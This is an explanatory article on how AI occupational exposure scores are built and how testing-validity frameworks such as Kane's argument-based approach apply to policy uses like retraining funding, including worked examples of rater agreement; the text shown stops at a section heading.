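# Validating the AI exposure and capability indices that policymakers rely on

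## How AI exposure scores are built and where policy uses them

An AI exposure score estimates how much a job's tasks overlap with what AI can do, or with what people already use it for. Economists produce these scores for hundreds of occupations at a time. Governments, think tanks and newspapers use them to describe which workers AI may affect.

Court reporters, who make the word-for-word record of legal proceedings, score 0.96 out of 1 in the most widely cited set of AI exposure scores. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, got that figure by having GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, rate the job's tasks. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rated the same occupation with seven newer models and got 0.21. General pediatricians also dropped, from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. AI systems became much more capable between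 the two studies, so progress in AI cannot explain the court reporters' drop. It came from changes in the procedure, each of which can move a score even when the job stays the same. Mouchel and colleagues rewrote the rubric (the rules a rater follows), showed their raters news articles and facts about each workplace, told them to judge a task by the part that takes up most of its time, and then weighted the ratings to fit records of how people use Anthropic's Claude.

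Policymakers want a single score for each occupation because money for retraining is limited and they have to decide which occupations come first. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* calls for targeted policy instead of sweeping intervention, which requires a list of occupations to target. Detailed measurements of how workers use AI and how firms adopt it would be better, but *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers*, from the think tank Equitable Growth, points out that nobody has them. State agencies want the scores too. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the labor economist Michelle Yin was helping workforce agencies in Maine and Virginia design programs when she found that the scores change with the model that does the rating. The scores are also convenient because they attach to standard occupational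 codes, so an analyst can quickly join them to official employment and wage figures and estimate how many workers are exposed.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Nearly every exposure score breaks a job into smaller parts. *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (White House Council of Economic Advisers, 2024) places this idea in a line of research that includes work by Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) on computers. Computers replaced people in many routine tasks, which were common in middle-class jobs, and made people who did certain abstract tasks more productive. On this view, a technology affects particular tasks, and its effect on a job depends on how much of the job those tasks make up. For example, a pediatrician whose notes are written up by software still has to examine the child.

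The task-based view is an assumption. Eloundou and colleagues write that it is unclear whether occupations break down fully into tasks, and that if the breakdown misrepresents how people work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated."

The list of tasks usually comes from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a US Department of Labor database that describes more than 900 occupations. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 core studies of AI's impact on work and found that 16 used O\*NET. The database describes each occupation at several levels of detail. The finest level has roughly 19,000 task statements, each written for a particular occupation. A broader level has about 2,000 detailed work activities, which different occupations share, and a still broader one has 41 activities. O\*NET also rates every occupation on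 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension or arm-hand steadiness.

Exposure scores can depend on whether raters judge activities shared across occupations or the tasks specific to each one. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of "Execute sales or other financial transactions," an activity shared by gambling cage workers and online merchants. It means cashing checks for patrons at a counter for the cage worker and e-mailing a confirmation for the merchant. A rater who sees only the shared activity has to give both the same rating.

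### The rubric of Eloundou and colleagues

The 2023 rubric puts one question to each task: would access to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, cut the time a worker needs by at least half, at equal quality? Equal quality means that the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The imagined worker has average expertise and a laptop. The imagined model handles text in and text out, with up to 2,000 words of context and no knowledge of the past year. The answer puts the task into a category:

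- E0, no exposure. The model does not halve the time, or the quality drops. Tasks that need a lot of human interaction, such as demonstrations in person, belong here by rule.
- E1, direct exposure. The model on its own, through a chat window, halves the time. Translating, editing, writing code and summarizing a medium-length document are typical.
- E2, exposure through added software. The model alone would not do it, but it is easy to imagine software built on top of it that would, for instance by searching a company's own records or fetching current facts from the internet.

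A further label, E3, covers tasks that need image capabilities, but "GPTs are GPTs" counts these as E2 in all its analyses. Its authors, along with annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, used the rubric to label the shared work activities and some of the tasks. GPT-4 used it to label every task in every occupation. The paper calls the 50 percent threshold "somewhat arbitrary." Its authors set it high partly because they guessed that real time savings would fall short of their estimates.

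From there the score is a matter of counting. Let E1 and E2 stand for the shares of an occupation's tasks that carry each label. Eloundou and colleagues then define three measures:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

γ = E1 + E2

They treat α as a lower bound and γ (printed as ζ in the 2023 text) as an upper bound. Their default, β, gives half credit to tasks that still need extra software, since building and adopting that software takes investment.

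Suppose a grants officer at a small museum has ten tasks. The job and its labels are invented, but the labels follow the rubric.

| Task | Label | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Draft letters to applicants | E1 | supplemental |
| Proofread the newsletter | E1 | supplemental |
| Translate application forms | E1 | supplemental |
| Check applications against the museum's own files | E2 | core |
| Summarize 80-page project reports | E2 | core |
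| Answer payment queries from the internal database | E2 | core |
| Look up new funding programs online | E2 | supplemental |
| Inspect funded projects on site | E0 | core |
| Chair the selection meeting | E0 | core |
| Interview applicants in person | E0 | core |

If every task counts equally, α is 0.30, β is 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.50, and γ is 0.70. But O\*NET marks some tasks as core and others as supplemental, and Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks double weight in part of their results. The ten tasks then have a total weight of 16, with 3 from the E1 tasks and 7 from the E2 tasks, so α is 0.19, β is 0.41 and γ is 0.63. An analyst who calls every occupation with a β of at least 0.5 "highly exposed" would include the grants officer if tasks are weighted equally, but not if core tasks count double.

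The half credit for E2 has much larger effects. Mouchel and colleagues kept the 2023 labels, varied only that weight, and counted the US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5. They got 5.5 million with no credit for E2 tasks, 36.2 million with the usual half credit, and 74.1 million with full credit. They argue that no data can settle the right weight, because it depends on how much unbuilt software should count as exposure today. That seems right to me, though data could show how quickly firms build the software.

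The labels also become outdated as AI improves. A current chatbot can read an 80-page report and search the web unaided, and Mouchel and colleagues assume a system of about that kind in their 2026 rubric. Relabeling those two tasks as E1 raises the grants officer's α from 0.30 to 0.50, although the job has not changed.

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that around 80 percent of US workers could see at least 10 percent of their tasks affected, and about 19 percent could see at least half affected. Their exposure measure is a proxy for potential economic impact and does not distinguish between AI helping a worker and AI replacing one. They did not predict when, or how widely, firms would adopt the technology. They treated neither the human nor the GPT-4 ratings as ground truth, and they warned that their annotators knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations.

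### Abilities and patents

Another widely used index starts from human abilities instead of tasks. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, introduced the AI Occupational Exposure measure, or AIOE, and Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, adapted it to language models. The construction begins with ten AI applications, among them image recognition, translation, speech recognition and strategy games. Survey respondents judged how closely each application relates to each of O\*NET's 52 abilities, which gives a grid of 520 numbers. Write x(i, j) for the relatedness of application i to ability j. The exposure of an ability is the sum down its column:

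A(j) = Σᵢ x(i, j)

The exposure of occupation k is the average of those ability scores, weighted by how prevalent (L) and how important (I) each ability is in the job:

AIOE(k) = Σⱼ A(j) × L(j, k) × I(j, k) ÷ Σⱼ L(j, k) × I(j, k)

Suppose there are only two abilities, oral expression with an exposure of 6 and arm-hand steadiness with an exposure of 1. A job that puts 80 percent of its weight on oral expression and 20 percent on arm-hand steadiness scores 6 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 5. A job with the weights reversed scores 2.

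The respondents judge only whether an AI application and a human ability are related, not whether an AI system can do a piece of work or how much time it would save. This makes the index easy to update. For the 2023 version, Felten and colleagues set the weight of every application except language modeling to zero and reran the same formula. The new scores correlate at 0.979 with the old ones, but telemarketers replaced genetic counselors at the top of the list, with a long run of college teachers next.

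The paper uses the word "exposure" to stay agnostic about whether AI substitutes for workers or augments them. It gives telemarketers as an example. Software could feed live prompts to a human caller, or a bot could make the call, and the score would be the same.

Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, measured the overlap between the text of AI patents and the text of job task descriptions, so a task scores high when patents describe doing much the same thing. According to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, he compiled 8,000 verb-object pairs from 16,400 patents. His index differs from others because he first applied the method to software and industrial robots, and found that the occupations it marked as highly exposed had gone on to lose employment and wages. He then used the fitted relationship to predict the effects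 of AI. His "exposure" therefore means exposure to automation, which is narrower and more worrying than exposure that could mean AI either replaces workers or helps them.

The indices are built from such different inputs that there is little reason to expect them to agree, and some do not. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (2026) reports that Webb's scores are essentially uncorrelated with the AIOE (r = 0.03) and with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues (r = −0.03). In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem by using several indices side by side, including Felten's and Webb's, and noting that each rests on different assumptions about what AI can do.

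Usage-based measures score an occupation by how much of its work appears in conversations with an AI product such as Anthropic's Claude or Microsoft's Copilot. Researchers match anonymized conversations to O\*NET tasks or activities to calculate the scores. The scores reflect what users of that one product ask it to do.

Capability indices summarize how well AI systems perform across a set of tests. They don't cover occupations, but people cite them in the same debates as exposure scores. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) uses one of them, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to show how old the 2023 exposure scores are. The best models of 2026 score 26 percent higher on that index than GPT-4.

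### From research paper to policy document

Lund and colleagues, who work at Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company, trace the use of the 2023 scores in three years of later work by universities, research organizations, AI companies and government bodies. They include a 2026 Brookings piece by Heck and colleagues on career pathways only because it draws on two other studies that built on the scores. A Danish study of chatbot adoption used the scores to decide which occupations to track, and a British analysis of jobs and wages used them as one of four exposure measures. Both required converting American occupational codes to another classification. The Danish team could keep only the occupations that matched cleanly, and the British author had to assume that the categories were equivalent.

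According to Lund and colleagues, people who reuse the scores often leave out the limits that the original authors named. The scores describe an early-2023 model, American jobs, and work divided into separate tasks, and these limits compound when someone applies the scores to another country in another year. O\*NET, for instance, has no category for data workers, the people who prepare and label the material used to train AI systems, many of them in poorer countries. The definition of exposure also tends to loosen with reuse. Lund and colleagues' own summary first describes exposure as the share of tasks a language model tool "can assist with," which covers far more tasks than the tool can complete in half the time, and mentions the halving of time only later.

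The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, has used exposure measures carefully. It cited Eloundou and colleagues among several similar measures but built its own index, which marks 16 of O\*NET's 41 broad activities as exposed to AI and compares their importance in each occupation with that of the rest. It called workers "potentially AI-vulnerable" if they had high exposure and their jobs required only a low level of difficulty in the exposed activities, and it hoped that identifying them in advance would help target assistance. Eloundou and colleagues had left open whether AI helps or displaces workers. The council assumed that AI is more likely to help where an activity is complex and difficult, because replacing the person costs more. It acknowledged that this was an assumption and that it could not separate AI's effects from those of earlier technologies.

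Other users were less careful. Heartland Forward, a think tank, used the Felten index in *Heartland has less to fear from AI* as a framework for evaluating likely "dislocations," after arguing that AI would probably replace human skills faster than new occupations appear. Felten and colleagues had chosen the term "exposure" to avoid that reading. A low AIOE score does not mean that a region has less to fear, and workers in a region with a high score may get better tools. Brookings presented Webb's method as showing "in precise, objective terms" what AI can or may soon do at work. Webb's patent counts are reasonably objective, but a patent is evidence that somebody thought an invention worth protecting, not that it led to a product that works in an office. Webb's check against history covered software and robots, not AI.

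State governments have started to use exposure as a monitoring tool. The California Unemployment AI Tracker, which researchers created with the state's Employment Development Department, shows that unemployment claims rose among highly exposed workers who were highly educated, worked in San Francisco or worked in technology. According to Equitable Growth, the tracker's creators caution that other economic forces could have produced the same pattern.

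The task-based view now appears in bills in Congress. The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, a Senate bill, states that AI's most immediate effects are occurring "at the task, skill, and workflow level," rather than through the wholesale elimination of occupations. The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, also a Senate bill, calls for employment forecasts with prediction intervals, partly to inform changes to grants for training programs. An exposure score cannot meet that request because it is not a forecast, and Eloundou and colleagues declined to make one. The bill would also require recurring analysis of "highly impacted occupations," according to the trade publication FedScoop, which means someone will have to decide which occupations qualify.

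The U.S. government may soon have more AI impact measures of its own, in addition to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' exposure categories. In a June 2026 report for the O\*NET program, Putka and colleagues recommended that the program develop 16 AI impact indices. They wanted it to depend as little as possible on outside data, because private sources may not keep their figures up to date.

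## Writing down the claim: validity as an argument for a use

Even if the O\*NET program published all 16 of those indices, a state agency might still not know whether to use any of them to decide who gets retraining money. Schools have long had the same problem with test scores, which they know are imperfect but want to act on. Specialists in educational and psychological testing have developed a method for deciding when that is reasonable. Most of them consider a score valid only for a particular interpretation and use. Someone has to write down the reasoning that leads from the score to the use, and then look for flaws in it. For example, an exposure score of 0.5 can accurately summarize how raters labeled a list of tasks but be a poor guide to who will need a new job.

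### Measuring something nobody can observe

An employer who gives applicants a test with blocks can record their job output some months later and correlate it with their test scores. Job output is the criterion. If the correlation is high, the employer doesn't need a theory of what the test measures.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, dealt with qualities like anxiety that have no such criterion. Both had served on an American Psychological Association committee that had to decide what a publisher should check before releasing a test. They called the unobservable quality a construct, and argued that a tester can still check a score for it by working out what a theory of the construct predicts and seeing whether the scores fit.

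Exposure to AI is a construct too, because nobody can look up an occupation's true exposure. It differs from the share of workers who use AI, since a firm may forbid a tool that would save its staff hours of work. It also differs from employment, which rises and falls for many reasons.

In their 1955 article, Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to predict sweaty palms, but not to conclude that X measures proneness to anxiety. X might measure academic ambition, because ambitious students would also sweat over a failed exam. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add further invented findings. X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or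 career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. They called the web of expected relations around a construct its nomological network, "nomological" meaning lawlike.

The contents of the network depend on what people mean by the construct. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. The same ambiguity affects "exposure". Falling employment in high-scoring occupations would support Webb's score, which he meant as a measure of automation. It would neither support nor undermine the AIOE, because Felten and colleagues left open whether AI replaces workers or helps them.

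When two tests meant to measure the same construct fail to correlate, either test may be flawed, or there may not be a single construct to measure. The near-zero correlation between Webb's scores and the AIOE could have any of these causes, and the correlation alone cannot show which.

A new measure can also become better than the criterion first used to check it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot or cold. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, for instance by giving nearly the same melting point for different samples of a material, and physicists later found a theory that explained why they worked. Today nobody corrects a thermometer by touch. Language models' ratings of tasks could likewise become better than those of human raters, but agreement with human raters would only be the start of the case for that.

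Researchers have mostly not done this work. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that psychologists widely use the term "construct validity" but few test a network, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### From Messick's definition to Kane's two arguments

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in a 1989 chapter of the handbook *Educational Measurement* that validity is a single judgment about all the evidence on what a score means and how people use it. By the 1980s, testers had developed a habit of picking one type of validity from a list. Messick's definition instead covers the "adequacy and appropriateness of inferences and actions" that people base on scores. He named two ways for a score to go wrong. A test can leave out part of what it is meant to measure, or it can pick up something else, as an algebra test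 does when the questions are hard to read. An exposure score would have the first fault if its rubric ignored speech and images, and the second if it rose with the number of office words in a task description.

He also brought in the consequences of testing, though more narrowly than his critics sometimes suggest. Harm from a test counts against its validity only when the harm comes from one of those two faults.

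Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, accepted most of this but found it hard to use. The literature gave detailed instructions for collecting each kind of evidence but little guidance on which kind to collect, so testers could collect whatever was easiest and stop there. Kane compares them to passengers whose pilot has lost radio and compass but reports that they are making excellent time because of a tailwind.

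His remedy uses two arguments. The tester first writes out the interpretive argument, the chain of inferences and assumptions from the test score to the conclusion or decision. The tester then builds a validity argument, the case for believing that chain. The first argument determines what evidence the second one needs. In the formative stage, the tester spells out the chain, fits the test to it and makes a first case that it is plausible. In the summative stage, the tester tries to refute it, starting with the most doubtful assumption, because more support for something everyone already believes adds very little. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) calls the first argument the interpretation/use argument, which makes the use explicit.

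In his later work, Kane describes each link with terms from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. An argument moves from data to a claim. The warrant is the general rule that justifies this step, the backing is the evidence for that rule, and a rebuttal is a circumstance in which the rule fails. Suppose the data is the score of 0.96 for court reporters, and the claim is that a language model could halve the time most of their tasks take. The warrant is that tasks the raters label as exposed take half as long with a model. Timed trials with working court reporters would be backing. A rebuttal might be that the raters had only a one-line description of each task and misjudged what the work involves.

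### The five sources of evidence

The testing profession's shared rules are in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. The 2014 edition defines validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a test's scores for a proposed use. It describes five sources of evidence, each of which has a counterpart for an exposure index.

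- Test content. Do the questions cover the subject? For an index, do the O\*NET task statements cover the work people do in that job?
- Response processes. Do test takers solve the problems in the way the tester assumes, and do markers apply the intended standard? For an index, does the rater think about time saved, or react to words such as "write" and "analyze"?
- Internal structure. Do the parts of the test hang together as the theory of the construct predicts? For an index, does it make sense to add tasks that need only a chatbot to tasks that need new software and report one number?
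- Relations to other variables. Do the scores go with the things they should go with, and not with others? This is where AI use, wages and rival indices come in.
- Consequences of testing. Do the promised benefits arrive, and do any harms come from a flaw in the score?

The argument determines how much of each of the five kinds of evidence a given use needs, so they are not a checklist. The 2014 edition is still the latest listed in Testing Standards' *History of the Standards*. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the people who are writing a new one. The handbook that carried Messick's chapter, and later one by Kane, reached its fifth edition in December 2025, according to NCME's *Fifth Edition of Educational Measurement Published*.

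### The four steps in a placement test

In Kane's example, a college uses an algebra test to decide whether new students go straight into calculus or take a remedial algebra course first. Suppose the test has 20 questions and the cut-off is 12 correct answers, so a student who gets 11 takes the remedial course. Going from the answer sheet to that placement involves four inferences: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. The 1990 report discusses the last three, and Kane's later versions add scoring.

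Scoring turns the student's answers into a score of 11. This step is valid only if the answer key is right, the marker follows it, and nothing systematically raises or lowers scores. A misprinted question would make the step invalid.

Generalization treats the 11 as typical of what the student would get with other questions, on another day, from another marker. Kane points out that people say "John got a 60" and leave out that he got it on May 6 in auditorium B from Professor Jones. They assume that these details don't matter, but sometimes they do. If scores typically vary by about 2 points from one version of the test to the next, a student who would average 13 over many versions has nearly one chance in four of getting 11 or less on any one version and ending up in the wrong course.

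In the extrapolation step, the college infers from students' algebra on a test how well they will handle the algebra in a calculus class. This assumes that the class requires the skills on the test, which the college can check by listing the algebra that students have to use in the course. The inference would fail if the calculus teacher taught the necessary algebra along the way, because low scorers would then pass anyway.

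Such a teacher would not weaken the claim that the test measures skill in algebra. But if the test turned out to measure reading ability, the conclusions about both algebra and calculus would fail. Kane concludes more generally that a score can keep its meaning after one of its uses has failed, and that later links in the argument depend on earlier ones.

The decision step needs the most assumptions and usually gets the least attention. Suppose that 40 percent of low scorers and 85 percent of high scorers would pass calculus if they took it immediately. If the remedial course raises those figures to 65 and 87 percent, sending the low scorers there makes sense. If it raises the low scorers' figure only to 41 percent, they lose a term and gain almost nothing. The test predicts equally well in both cases which students will struggle, so its predictive power alone cannot justify the placement.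 The college also assumes that preventing failures justifies a second course, and that redesigning calculus to let students move at different speeds would not work better.

Some placement tests fail such checks. Johnson and Riazi applied Kane's method and a related one to a test that an institution in the Pacific used to place students in a developmental English program or exempt them from it. Their results raised serious doubt that the test was valid there, and they warned against using a standardized test without checking it locally. The same warning applies to analysts who use American exposure scores for Denmark or Britain.

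### "Highly exposed, so fund retraining"

A state agency might find court reporters at 0.96 in the 2023 scores of Eloundou and colleagues, call them highly exposed and fund retraining for them. Its reasoning would have the same four links.

The scoring step turns a list of tasks into a score of 0.96. The agency assumes that O\*NET's list describes what court reporters do, that GPT-4 applied the rubric as written, and that the formula combines the labels sensibly. The second assumption would be false if, for example, GPT-4 had marked a task as exposed because its description mentions transcripts, even though the model in the rubric takes only text and cannot hear a witness.

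For generalization, the agency assumes that another competent rater would also have arrived at a score near 0.96. Mouchel and colleagues got 0.21 for the same job, but they rewrote the rubric as well as changing the raters. Their score counts heavily against the claim that court reporters are exposed on any sensible definition, but it doesn't test a claim about the 2023 rubric alone. Justifying a retraining budget requires the broader claim, because a worker's prospects do not depend on which rubric a researcher chose.

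The agency's inference requires more extrapolation than the one in the placement test, first from task descriptions to real courtrooms and then to jobs. Courts would have to accept a record made by software, buy the software, and then employ fewer reporters instead of having the same reporters cover more hearings. Eloundou and colleagues claimed none of this. A rule requiring a certified human reporter would defeat the inference while it was in force, however good the software was.

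Finally, the agency has to assume that retraining helps. As with the remedial course, even a perfect forecast of which occupations will shrink would not show that a training program helps the people in them. The program has to lead to jobs that last and do more good than spending the same money on income support or on training other people. The agency also has to decide how high a score counts as "highly exposed," which means weighing the waste of training people who were safe against the harm of missing people who were not.

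On Kane's advice, the agency should put most of its effort into the last two steps, where the doubts are greatest. The easiest evidence to get is a correlation with another exposure index, since both tables already use standard occupation codes, but it bears mainly on the first two steps. The agency cannot check every assumption, because each check rests on further assumptions. Kane, like working scientists, would leave an assumption alone until there is a specific reason to doubt it. The agency can reasonably trust that the occupation codes match the employment statistics, but it has no similar grounds for trusting that retraining works.

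### The same score in other uses

To use the scores for another purpose, the agency would have to write a different argument, dropping some of the assumptions above and adding new ones.

| Use | What the argument needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking occupations, for example to choose which ones to survey | Rating errors of about the same size in every occupation | A rater who is generous to office work and strict with manual work |
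| Forecasting job loss | Figures for adoption, prices and demand, and a date | Customers who buy much more once the work gets cheaper |
| Tracking change over time | The same standard of rating at each date | A new rater or rubric between the two dates |

A ranking is the least demanding of the three. If GPT-4 had rated every occupation 0.1 too high, the order would stay the same. The survey team could therefore use the ranking without knowing the correct levels, but it could not conclude from the ranking alone that the top occupation faces much change.

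A forecast of job loss requires facts that no exposure score contains. Suppose AI cuts the hours each translation takes by 30 percent. If translations get cheaper and clients order 20 percent more of them, total hours fall to 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 of their original level. If clients order 50 percent more, total hours rise to 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 of that level. The exposure score is the same in both cases, so it cannot show on its own whether translators will lose work.

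Tracking change raises a different problem, because AI and the scoring procedures improve at the same time. Paralegals rose from 0.53 in the 2023 scores to 0.86 in those of Mouchel and colleagues, but the difference of 0.33 can't be interpreted as growth in exposure. Exam boards have the same problem when they replace one version of an exam with another, and they deal with it by linking the two, for example by giving both versions to comparable groups of students. An index maker could similarly apply the new procedure to the AI of 2023. If that gave paralegals 0.75, then 0.22 of the rise would come from the change in procedure and 0.11 from better AI.

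### Does the use belong to validity at all?

Some theorists think this definition of "validity" is too broad. The psychologists Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden proposed a much shorter one in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand. Under this definition, correlations with other variables may be evidence of validity, but neither they nor the consequences of using the test are part of it.

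This definition suits the exposure label for a single task better than the exposure score for a whole occupation. Whether a given model halves the time a task takes is a fact, and one can ask whether that fact caused the rater's label. An index maker who followed Borsboom and colleagues would run timed trials, and would also reword task statements without changing the work to see whether the labels change. The occupation score β, however, gives half credit to tasks that need extra software. That half credit is a convention, so no attribute in the world equals β and causes it to come out at 0.50. In that respect β resembles a consumer price index, which economists define by choosing a basket of goods. On this view an index maker could call the task labels valid or invalid, but would have to defend β as a convenient summary.

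Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that people use "validity" for two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for using it for some purpose, and that the confusion has held back both theory and practice. He would separate the two tasks. For an AI index, this would mean two documents. The researchers who build the index would defend its meaning, and the agency that spends money based on it would defend the spending, with its own evidence on costs and alternatives. Eloundou and colleagues would then defend their labels, and Heartland Forward would defend reading exposure as a measure of likely "dislocations."

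The disagreement is clearest when a score does harm. Suppose young people read that court reporters score 0.96, stop training for the job, and leave the courts short of staff. Messick would ask whether a flaw in the score had caused the shortage, and the later score of 0.21 would be a reason to think it had. Cizek would put the harm in the second document, as a matter for whoever published the scores as career advice. Borsboom and colleagues might call the shortage a disaster, but they would say it had no bearing on validity.

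They all agree that somebody has to justify the use, so they are partly arguing over the word "validity". The word still matters, because an agency that hears that an index "is valid" may think it has nothing left to justify. Cizek's division makes clear who must supply which evidence, and an index maker loses nothing by adopting it. But it works less well when a score's meaning changes with its use, as it does for exposure scores. "Exposed" means one thing to a researcher who counts tasks and another to an official who has a retraining budget, and no document about the first meaning will cover the second. It is therefore safer to follow Kane and write the use into the argument from the start.

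### The method reaches AI evaluation

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this way of thinking into computer science with *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They pointed out that many computer systems measure constructs without their designers saying so. Software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending infers something unobservable from arrests and other records, using assumptions that a designer could write down and test. In one of their examples, a system used the predicted cost of treating patients as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the system underestimated Black patients' needs. The conclusion about need could be wrong even if the cost predictions were accurate, which is a failure of extrapolation.

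*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same ideas to tests of AI systems themselves. It considers a hypothetical AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and compares two claims that someone might make on that evidence. One claim is that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, and the other is that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The second claim goes much further beyond the evidence and needs much more support.

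They propose settling three points about such a claim before looking for evidence. The first is whether the claim concerns a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy on one textbook's questions, or a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. The second is whether it concerns the property the test measured or a different one. The third is whether the reasoning goes straight from the score to the claim or passes through a construct, as when someone argues that olympiad success shows mathematical reasoning and that mathematical reasoning will produce good answers in linear algebra. An argument that passes through a construct needs evidence for both steps.

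Salaudeen and colleagues also object to discarding a test because it falls short of its most ambitious purpose. Olympiad problems may measure general reasoning poorly and still support a narrower claim about mathematics. Like Kane, they recommend narrowing the claim to what the evidence supports. Unlike Messick, they keep several kinds of validity separate instead of combining them into one, though they still include consequences.

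Scores for AI systems already inform decisions with legal force. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk. Developers of those models take on considerably more obligations. A regulator who relies on a benchmark score for this decision has to assume that the score tracks danger as well as skill. If it does not, a dangerous model with a low score could escape the extra obligations.

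## Checking that scores hold up across raters, models and rubric choices

Scoring and generalization are the easiest steps of the argument to check, because a researcher needs no data on jobs or wages. Someone else rates the same tasks, and the researcher compares the two sets of labels. If they differ a lot, a score such as 0.96 for court reporters partly reflects who did the rating. Close agreement is less conclusive, because two raters can make the same mistake.

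### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement, the share of tasks that two raters label the same way, is easy to compute but also easy to misread. Suppose Ana and Ben rate the same 200 tasks, and Ana marks 50 percent as exposed while Ben marks 14 percent.

| | Ben: exposed | Ben: not exposed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: exposed | 21 | 79 | 100 |
| Ana: not exposed | 7 | 93 | 100 |
| Total | 28 | 172 | 200 |

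They agree on 21 + 93 = 114 tasks, which is 57 percent. Now suppose Ben had drawn his 28 exposed tasks out of a hat. He and Ana would both have said "exposed" for about 0.50 × 0.14 = 7 percent of tasks and "not exposed" for 0.50 × 0.86 = 43 percent. They would have agreed on 50 percent without Ben reading a single task. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, expresses the agreement above chance as a share of the most there could be:

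κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.57 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.14

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as a standard minimum for strong agreement and notes that many texts set the minimum at 0.80. It also describes a case where three language models agreed on most answers in one category, but only because all three marked nearly every answer "False." They disagreed on which answers were the exceptions, so kappa was low. Agreement on exposure ratings could be misleading in the same way for any group of jobs where almost every task is labeled E0.

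Kappa combines disagreement about how strictly to rate with disagreement about which tasks are most exposed. Of Ben's 28 exposed tasks, 21 are also on Ana's list, so he may mostly be a stricter judge who ranks the tasks similarly. Even if all 28 had been on her list, kappa would be only (0.64 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.28. Ben's strictness would distort a count of exposed workers, but it wouldn't matter to an agency that only wants to know which occupations to survey first. A careful index maker therefore reports kappa together with each rater's average and the correlation between their rankings.

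### Human raters and GPT-4 in 2023

Eloundou and colleagues published how often their human raters and GPT-4 gave a task the same label, and the share of tasks each gave each label. Readers can use these figures to calculate chance agreement and an approximate kappa.

| Question | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a chatbot alone halve the time? (E1 or not) | 80.8% | 75% | 0.23 |
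| Does a chatbot halve it, alone or with added software? (E0 or not) | 82.1% | 50% | 0.64 |
| Which of E0, E1 and E2? | 65.6% | 39% | 0.44 |

The top two rows have almost the same percent agreement but very different kappas. For the chatbot alone, humans labeled about 15 percent of tasks E1 and GPT-4 labeled about 14 percent. But both chose E1 for only about 5 percent of all tasks, so GPT-4 gave a different label to roughly two in three of the tasks that humans labeled E1. The finding that around 15 percent of tasks are directly exposed therefore rests on two raters who mostly disagree about which tasks those are. They agree much more about whether a language model could help at all.

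Some of the disagreement comes from wording. When Eloundou and colleagues gave GPT-4 a second version of the rubric, its E1 labels correlated at only 0.61 with its earlier ones. They had also adjusted the prompt until GPT-4 agreed better with a sample of their own labels, so an unadjusted prompt would probably have agreed less with the human raters.

They noticed that the humans and the model tended to have trouble with a few kinds of task. Some, like meetings and negotiations, were tasks where a language model could help only if several people changed their habits. Others, such as counseling, call for human judgment because of a rule or custom. The rest, such as making reservations, can already be done by existing software. More careful raters would not resolve these cases, because the rubric doesn't specify how to score them. Each kind would need its own rule, and each rule would raise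 or lower the scores of some occupations.

Agreement between GPT-4 and human raters improves when task labels are averaged into occupation scores. If GPT-4 rates one of a paralegal's tasks too high and another too low, the errors cancel. Averaging does not remove a consistent bias, however, and GPT-4 tended to score the most exposed occupations lower than humans did.

### One rubric, three models

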